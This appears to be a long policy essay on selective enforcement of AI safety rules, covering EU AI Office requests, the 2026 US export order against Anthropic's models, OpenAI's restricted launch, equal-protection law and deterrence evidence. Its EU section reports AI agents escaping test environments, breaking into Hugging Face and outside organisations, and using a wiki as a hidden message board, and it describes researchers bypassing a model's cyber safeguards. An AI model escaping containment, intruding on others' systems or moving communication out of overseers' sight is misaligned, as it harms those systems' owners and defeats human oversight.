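Kleiman and Kilmer supported targeted enforcement with game theory and computer simulations. In their models, concentrating sanctions could tip a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance with less punishment than random enforcement needed, especially if the enforcer gave warnings first. This result depends on violations being easy to see and only punishment being scarce. Once firms comply, the enforcer's lawyers are free to pursue any new violation, so every firm still faces a credible threat. With AI developers, however, the scarce resource is often the team that finds out whether a violation has happened, and that team can investigate only one developer at a time.

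### A priority order for Alder and Birch

Suppose the weak regulator, with its capacity of 0.8 and the original penalty of 60, announces that it will check Alder first and move to Birch as soon as Alder has done its safety work. With the whole team on Alder, the chance of detection is 0.8 and the expected penalty is 48. This exceeds the gain of 30, so Alder complies. The team then moves to Birch, which faces the same expected penalty and also complies.

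For this to work, the regulator must be able to penalise Birch for safety work it skipped while waiting. If the regulator can penalise only what happens after its team arrives, Birch will skip the work until then and keep whatever lead it gains.

The race may also end before the regulator penalizes Birch. Let *d* be the chance of this, and assume that a penalty after the race ends does not deter, because the winner can easily afford it. Birch's expected penalty is then 48(1 − *d*). Birch complies only if this is at least 30, so *d* must be no more than 0.375.

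The longest wait this allows depends on the speed of the race. If the race has a 5 percent chance of ending in any month, *d* reaches 0.375 after about nine months. At 10 percent a month, it takes between four and five months. The table extends the example to five developers at the 5 percent rate, with three months for each check and the same gain of 30 for every firm.

| Place in the order | Wait | Chance that the race is over (*d*) | Expected penalty | Does its safety work? |
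|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0% | 48.0 | Yes |
| Second | 3 months | 14% | 41.2 | Yes |
| Third | 6 months | 26% | 35.3 | Yes |
| Fourth | 9 months | 37% | 30.3 | Yes, barely |
| Fifth | 12 months | 46% | 25.9 | No |

The fifth developer's compliance matters because one firm that skips its safety work may overtake the four that do theirs. Cutting each check to two months would make the fifth developer comply, because it would then wait eight months and face an expected penalty of about 32. Raising the maximum penalty from 60 to 120 would also help, because a firm would then comply as long as *d* stayed below about 0.69. At 5 percent a month, that gives the regulator almost two years.

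After the team leaves, Alder could still relapse on lasting duties, such as guarding a model against theft, and on its duties for the next model. The regulator therefore needs some cheaper way of noticing trouble, so that it knows when to return. A duty that a developer performs once for each model, such as an evaluation before release, does not carry this risk once Alder has done it for that model.

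The regulator could also keep part of its capacity on Alder when it turns to Birch. If it puts 0.6 on Birch and keeps 0.2 on Alder, the expected penalty is 36 for Birch, which is enough to deter Birch if *d* is small, but only 12 for Alder. If Alder has already been penalised once and a second penalty is three times as high, the ratio in New York's law, Alder faces 0.2 × 180 = 36 and stays careful. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid follows the same logic, with heavier sanctions for repeat offenders. This escalation does not help deter a developer with a clean record.

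### When a few developers influence the rest

A regulator might begin with the firm that others copy. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studied whether this kind of influence changes an AI race. It used Han and colleagues' race model, which has safe players and faster, unsafe ones, but placed the players in a network so that each raced only against its neighbours instead of against everyone.

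Placing the simulated players on a grid, with either four or eight neighbours each, barely changed the outcome compared with a population in which everyone could meet everyone. Other simulations used a "scale-free" network, meaning that most players have a few connections while a small number, the hubs, have very many. Unsafe conduct was much rarer in these networks across almost all the combinations of speed and risk that the researchers tried. It was rarer still when a player's neighbours also tended to be neighbours of each other.

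A common explanation in models of this type is that a hub takes part in many races at once, so its success or failure is large and its neighbours copy it. If the hub is unsafe, its neighbours become unsafe too, and it then has to share its prizes with them and run the risk of a disaster. A safe hub surrounded by safe imitators does better. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could exploit this unevenness by intervening carefully with a minority of participants, whom the others would then follow. The network also reduces the need for regulation.

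This is weak support for choosing targets at the frontier itself. The few companies at the top all compete for the same customers, which resembles the fully connected population, where the network did not help. The model better fits the wider industry, where thousands of smaller firms take their methods, and often their AI models, from a few leaders. A safety practice that the AI Office secured at one large developer might spread to these firms. But players in the model copy whoever earns more, so if enforcement visibly reduced the leader's earnings, its rivals would have a reason to do the opposite of what it did.

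### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office began at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with technical dialogues with providers that started in 2025. The European Commission had announced that these dialogues would continue after August 2026 and, if anything, intensify.

The first formal step came within weeks, although accounts differ on the day and the number of firms. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that requests for information went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 August. That date is too late, because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests had gone out that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for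 information* dates them to Monday 24 August. This is the best date available, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the authorities.

The figure of more than 30 companies covers only the requests about copyright, one of two sets. According to Virkkunen, these went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

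A separate set of requests about safety went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It has not published how many developers received the requests or which ones. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received one, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

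OpenAI and Anthropic were probably in that group. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the August requests went mainly to firms without informal contact with the AI Office. By mid-September the Commission had said it was in touch with both companies, but had not said whether either had received a formal request.

Events then made dialogue harder to defend. During the summer an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned the power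 to recall models.

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests. The European Commission had also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

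The Commission asked the two companies more questions in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is not certain that either company broke the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing, and both main incidents happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have no violation to punish, however serious the break-in.

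The rules for going further are in place. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission gets access to a model, picks independent experts and runs a case that may end in a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate draft regulation of 12 October, which covers finished AI systems rather than models. It applies to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine for these systems, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

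Long periods like these matter to a regulator that works through firms in order, because they let it pursue a violation that a firm committed while waiting its turn. They also allow a penalty to come so late that the market has already changed.

Critics want the AI Office to escalate enforcement faster. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In November three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders for the full sequence of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and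 asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

The critics are right to worry about credibility, because a pyramid may not persuade if nobody has seen its upper levels in use, but four months is not long. The platform cases that Christoph cites as a model of prompt enforcement had also produced no fines after a year. A slow start would damage the AI Office less than issuing an early withdrawal order and having the Court of Justice strike it down because the Act does not cover testing.

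### State enforcement in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the state's Attorney General appears not to have announced any penalty under it by early December. In the best-known complaint, reported by Fortune in February, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the company's published safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was complying with the law.

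The dispute shows how hard it would be to evenly enforce a duty that depends on each developer's own promises. If a rival with a vaguer framework had released an equally risky model, an Attorney General who correctly held both companies to their promises might sue only OpenAI, and so treat equal risks unequally.

New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, so these states have no record yet.

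### How even the record looks

The AI Office seems to have been even-handed on copyright. It wrote to more than 30 companies and chose them by what they had failed to do. A company could see why it was on the list and how it might have stayed off.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely on safety, and the AI Office questioned both about similar incidents at about the same time. Neither has gained much advantage over the other from the EU's action. Answering a request for information takes lawyers' and engineers' time, but the company can keep selling its model, so even an uneven set of requests would have caused few customers to switch so far.

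Huxiu also lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that broke into outside systems while under evaluation. Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, so it should expect more formal questions than its rivals, yet the reports of follow-up questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have sent Meta a request in August, may regard its incident as less serious, or may have pursued the two cases with the most publicity. Without a list of recipients, nobody outside the Commission can tell which explanation is right.

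Dialogue is harder still to compare. A provider in close contact with the AI Office may be answering the same questions as one that received a formal request, with less paperwork, or it may equally be getting more time and gentler treatment. Washington is also applying political pressure. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another digital law. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission is being patient because it believes in escalating gradually or because it fears retaliation.

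California's enforcement will be no easier to judge, because developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027 will leave out the companies' names. The first useful comparison will probably come when a regulator penalises a developer for something a rival has visibly done too.

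## The case against discretion, and the 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, two months before the AI Office gained its powers, the US Commerce Department restricted the two newest models of a single developer, Anthropic, because of a weakness that Anthropic said rival models shared. The department published no standard for when it would act. People who hold the third view of enforcement see the missing standard as the main danger. They accept that a regulator cannot pursue everyone, but they want outsiders to be able to check why it picked one company.

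When an official gives no reasons for a decision, the public cannot tell whether it was made on sound evidence, out of a grudge or as a favour, and even an honest official cannot prove which. Companies that do not know the rule will try to stay on good terms with whoever applies it, which may mean keeping quiet about the government's mistakes or their own.

Arbitrary enforcement can also weaken deterrence. In the two-developer example, Alder gains 30 by skipping its safety work, and a 0.6 chance of a penalty of 60 deters it. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an official who dislikes Alder would penalise it even if it had done everything right. Skipping the work then raises the chance of a penalty only from 0.2 to 0.6, which adds 0.4 × 60 = 24 to Alder's expected penalty. That is less than the 30 it gains, so Alder skips the work.

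Defenders of discretion answer that an official who learns of a serious flaw in a popular model cannot spend a year drafting a standard, and that a detailed public standard may help people get around it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection. Other sources say in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had made clear to Anthropic that the release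 would be the first test of the week-old executive order on voluntary government review.

On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

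Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Customers lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

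This may have been the purpose. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, believes the government wanted the model off the market for all users and used export law because it had no other tool (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*).

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to users the government had approved. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that all the organisations approved on 26 June were American, although the ban had also cut off cyber defenders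 in partner countries. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### What rival models could do

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

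Anthropic ran this comparison in its own defence. It also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

An administration official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration in future. According to Digital Today, The Information reported on 13 June that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other AI companies.

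Anthropic and the official could both be right, because Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had produced with what rival models could produce, while the official compared what the models could do without their safeguards. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A bypass in Fable 5 could therefore matter more than the same bypass in GPT-5.5 if someone extended it. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of these special abilities and that no tester had found a general way to switch off the safeguards. According to Digital Today, Anthropic also argued that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on part of a cybersecurity benchmark.

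Whether the companies' conduct was comparable depends on which of these comparisons counts, and no published rule specified which. Under a comparator test, the department would have had to check rival models for the same problem before acting against one model, so it would at least have had to choose which comparison to use.

Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. Besides training the new classifier, it invited outside researchers to report further bypasses and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to grade them. Its proposal scores a bypass on four points:

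- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. A source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) in July that an agreed scale like this might have made the export controls unnecessary.

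### The government's account

Officials say they tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem led to the order. Another told Politico that the government turned to export law only after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

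A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything and says that officials gave no details in the first call. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach that day, but they agree that the government asked for a voluntary withdrawal and did not get one. Officials thus tried persuasion before compulsion, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but they went from its base almost to its top in less than a day.

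Officials gave different reasons for the order. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter, an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. That would be a strong reason to treat Anthropic differently from its rivals, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A published explanation would have made clear which reason the order rested on, and therefore what Anthropic had to do to end it.

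Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the best on-record defence of the order in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models. No other department reviewed the letter, and Kessler said that none had to.

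Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account is hard to reconcile with an order based on the department's own assessment. CAISI may have changed its view after further review, or the department may have relied on evidence it has not published.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended export controls more broadly in an October interview with The Information. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael considered them appropriate for that purpose and cited past limits on encryption exports. He said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model, and that people could count on the administration to act "with urgency" in a real emergency.

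Speed is the strongest argument for discretion. A state attorney general suing for $1 million could not have taken a dangerous model off the market by that evening. But Michael defended the controls as a tool against companies that do not cooperate, while Kessler had justified the order by the model's risk. A company can be uncooperative and still have a safe product. Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway, which is supposed to be voluntary.

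### OpenAI's turn

Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote after the order that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Events over the next two weeks partly tested these explanations. Officials who simply wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had good reason to let OpenAI launch its next model while Fable 5 was off the market.

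Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the US government's first such request to an American AI company. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and expected to stagger the release. It had not expected a limit of around 20 partners or government approval of each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the limits but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

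| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Compulsory licence requirement | Request |
| Stage | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by the company's account | A month of talks, with the strictest limits coming late |
| Users in the meantime | None | About 20 partners |
| No general access | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |

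The general public therefore went without Fable 5 for about 18 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. From 26 June to 1 July, neither company could sell its newest model freely. The treatment of GPT-5.6 also fits what the official had told Axios on 13 June about future models at Mythos' level. This is good evidence that the order against Anthropic was not simply the result of a grudge.

It does not settle the matter, because recalling a product is worse than launching it late. Anthropic had to cut off customers who were already using Fable 5, whereas OpenAI's customers kept GPT-5.5 while they waited for a better model. OpenAI also had time to negotiate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

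The restrictions on OpenAI also came after two weeks of criticism. On 18 June, for example, the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office challenged Lutnick about an action that "concerned a single AI model". A dated standard would show whether officials were applying one they already had on 12 June or adopted one afterwards to make the first decision look even-handed.

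### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Suspicion of a grudge followed a contract dispute. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth gave Amodei three days on 24 February to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

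The designation is not enforcement of a safety rule, since the Pentagon is a customer and may choose its suppliers. But it bears on the motive for the export order, because it shows that a powerful official was angry with Anthropic three months earlier. Hegseth celebrated when the order came, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his comment that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

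Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Different officials also ran them: Lutnick signed the export letter, and Bessent took Amazon's call. The 18 June edition of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes a source who describes Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. It also reports a clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. When responsibility is this unsettled, a company's treatment could depend on which official hears a complaint first.

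Courts have divided over the Pentagon's decision. In August a federal court in California ruled one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Both rulings could stand because they concern different statutes.

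On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

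### Licensing without a licensing law

Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, yet many observers think the government now has a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest version of this argument. It argues that several steps together created the system: the government forced one developer's models off the market, another developer then accepted limits on its launch, and the public release of GPT-5.6 followed approval from Washington. After that, it argues, no developer could treat a government request as optional. A person familiar with the June order told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House."

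The White House rejects this description, and said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release. The government has also rarely used compulsion, and Altman called the process "very productive". But the talks he was describing took place a few weeks after a competitor had lost its best product, and he might have praised them regardless.

The present arrangement lacks the protections that normally come with a licence. An applicant for a building permit can read the criteria, demand reasons for a refusal and appeal, but AI developers cannot read the criteria used to review their models. In early August the administration finished its framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. In early November the administration was refusing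 to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Secrecy makes abuse possible even if none has happened. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. The left-leaning organisation has little trust in this administration, but it concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that another government might also have issued it. Smith, whose company sells AI models and has invested in OpenAI, thinks Washington was right to act but objects to "regulation without transparent or complete rules", because businesses cannot plan without rules.

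The arrangement may also make AI less safe. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had shown the government its plans beforehand and still lost its model three days after the launch. It responded by promising more openness, but a developer that trusted officials less might share as little as the law allowed.

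### Did the order cost Anthropic customers?

The shutdown came at a bad time for sales. Developers often subsidise a new model at first to win users. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions for two weeks before charging extra, but the order cut that period short, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out. After the relaunch, Anthropic included it again until 7 July, up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. Subscribers therefore had about eleven days of included access, split by a gap in which they could try alternatives.

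Yet press reports indicate that the company's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) rose 38 percent, from $47 billion in May, before the shutdown, to $65 billion in July, after it. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, and Fable 5 had been available for less than four days, too short a time to account for much of the company's income.

The figures do not show that the order was harmless, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without it. Its actual growth was close to 18 percent a month. At 20 percent, it would have reached about $68 billion in annualised revenue, which would mean the order cost it about $3 billion. At 15 percent, it would have reached only $62 billion, and the order would appear to have helped. Either rate is plausible for a company growing this fast.

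Spending data indicate that Fable 5's price slowed its adoption, which suggests that the shutdown mattered less, but the two causes overlap. The order shortened the period in which subscribers could get used to the model before paying extra, so some who gave it up because of the price might have stayed after a full trial.

A single 18-day shutdown at one company, in a summer when many new models were released, cannot support a causal estimate of its effects. Economists would normally compare Anthropic with a similar company that the government had not restricted. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but it was under its own restrictions from 26 June and released GPT-5.6 eight days after Fable 5 returned. Economists also cannot compare affected customers with unaffected ones, because every Fable 5 user lost access at once.

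The shutdown may also have hurt Anthropic's American rivals. Politicians in France, Britain and Canada treated it as a warning against relying on US technology, and Smith said that foreign customers would not buy without confidence in "continuity of supply". If foreign buyers turned away from all American models, Anthropic's share of the US industry would not change, and comparing it with OpenAI would not show the loss.

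### What a company would have to prove in court

A developer could first argue that the Commerce Department lacked the power to issue such an order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on this ground on 23 June. The department had treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite position on remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's likely reading "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because export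 law's broad definition of technology might cover some of a model's answers.

The export statute exempts the department's decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. So a developer might not get even the limited review for "patent abuse of discretion" that the Supreme Court allowed Moog Industries in 1958. It could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

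Unequal treatment can be challenged as unconstitutional, and the classic case is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get the consent of the city's supervisors, but set no criteria for granting it. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants. The Supreme Court held that officials violate the Constitution when they apply a law that appears fair "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

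Few claimants have evidence that stark. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles asked for the prosecutors' files after showing that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases that the federal public defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused, holding that defendants must first offer some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people of another race. To win the claim itself, they must prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose.

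A company that cannot allege discrimination based on race or religion may bring a "class of one" claim, which the Court recognised in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). A village had demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of Grace Olech's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked other owners for only 15 feet. A claimant must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in the same situation and had no rational basis for doing so. The Court narrowed these claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). It reasoned that some decisions depend on individual judgement, and that a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of many need not explain the choice.

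Anthropic would probably lose such a case over the June order. It would have to name a rival that was in the same situation and that the department knowingly left alone. GPT-5.5 produced the same results in Anthropic's tests, but officials could reply that it was a weaker model. A court would probably accept that as a rational basis for treating the two differently, especially on a matter of national security. GPT-5.6 may have been as strong, but the government restricted it too.

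Secret standards make selective enforcement even harder to prove. Commerce sends letters like Anthropic's confidentially, so a developer may not know whether a rival has received one. It also cannot see the rival's test results or show whether the rival met an unpublished threshold. Under *Armstrong*, a claimant needs evidence before a court will open the government's files, but most of the evidence here would be in those files.

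Retaliation for speech can be easier to prove, because the claim depends more on evidence of officials' motives than on finding an identical rival, and officials sometimes reveal their motives in public. Anthropic won on this ground in California, but the ruling came in August, about five months after the designation. The export order lasted 18 days, so a developer that challenged a similar order could win long after its customers had chosen another model.

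## Does punishing one firm restrain its rivals? Evidence from antitrust and pollution control

Penalising one firm can deter its rivals from breaking the rule, but it can also help them win the penalised firm's customers. The case for selective enforcement depends on the first effect outweighing the second. Economists have measured both, mostly in separate studies. The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from American paper mills.

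### Paper mills that watched their neighbours

Pulp and paper mills release waste that clouds rivers and uses up their oxygen. US permits limit how much a mill may release, and large mills must report their own discharges every month. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses these reports to examine how other mills behaved after a regulator fined one of them. The data cover 217 mills under 23 state and federal authorities. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills broke their limits 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

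In the year after a mill was fined, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. The fine's general effect on all mills was a 64 percent drop, and adding the fined mill's own extra response raised this only to 67 percent. In the second year, the estimated general effect was only a 27 percent drop, which could have been due to chance.

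The fines alone can hardly explain such a response. Regulators imposed about one fine for every 18 violations, so the expected fine was less than $3,000 per violation. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills also suffer from bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator. In their account, mills do not know how strict the regulator is, so they learn from what happens to their neighbours and give recent cases the most weight.

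Regulators did not choose at random when to fine, however. If a state appoints a stricter official who fines one mill and also telephones all the others, the estimated effect of the fine will include the effect of the calls. Shimshack and Ward control for national trends and for lasting differences between states and mills, but these controls would not account for the new official. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any of the fines, so a few such appointments could affect the estimate.

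The same data include 44 formal orders, notices and settlements that carried no fine. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from these on the mill concerned or on its neighbours. That counts against Christoph's impression that online platforms changed their approach once the Commission began asking questions. It also gives little reason to expect the AI Office's requests for information to restrain developers that did not receive one. A withdrawal order is far more costly and may restrain other developers.

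A mill that paid a $48,000 penalty did not lose a noticeable share of the paper market, so the study measures deterrence among rivals that had almost nothing to gain from the penalty.

### Price-fixing cases and other sellers

Price-fixing cases are closer to the problem because the firms involved sell the same product. Block, Nold and Sidak (1981), in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, studied white bread in 20 US cities from 1965 to 1976, when the Justice Department investigated bread for price fixing more often than any other product. After the department filed a case, the gap between the price of a loaf and its cost narrowed by about 4.5 percentage points in the city concerned and by about 2 points elsewhere in the region, according to *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a UK government review of such studies.

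As with the mills, the official penalties were small. Fines averaged about 0.3 percent of a bakery's annual sales, and no defendant in the cases examined went to prison. Bakers had more to fear from their customers. After a government case, customers could bring a class action, a joint lawsuit on behalf of many buyers, and claim triple damages. These settlements averaged nearly 3 percent of annual sales. When Block and colleagues split the period in two, they found that government cases had a clear effect on neighbouring cities only after class actions became a real threat, around 1970.

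California's AI safety law provides no such second sanction. Only the Attorney General can sue for its penalty, so a $1 million fine would have to deter other developers by itself.

According to the UK government review, Feinberg and Park (2015) found that in South Korea, other firms' return on assets fell by about 0.3 percentage points in the year after the antitrust authority acted against a firm in their industry. Prices in the industry were 3.4 to 6.3 percent lower. Neither effect lasted beyond the first year.

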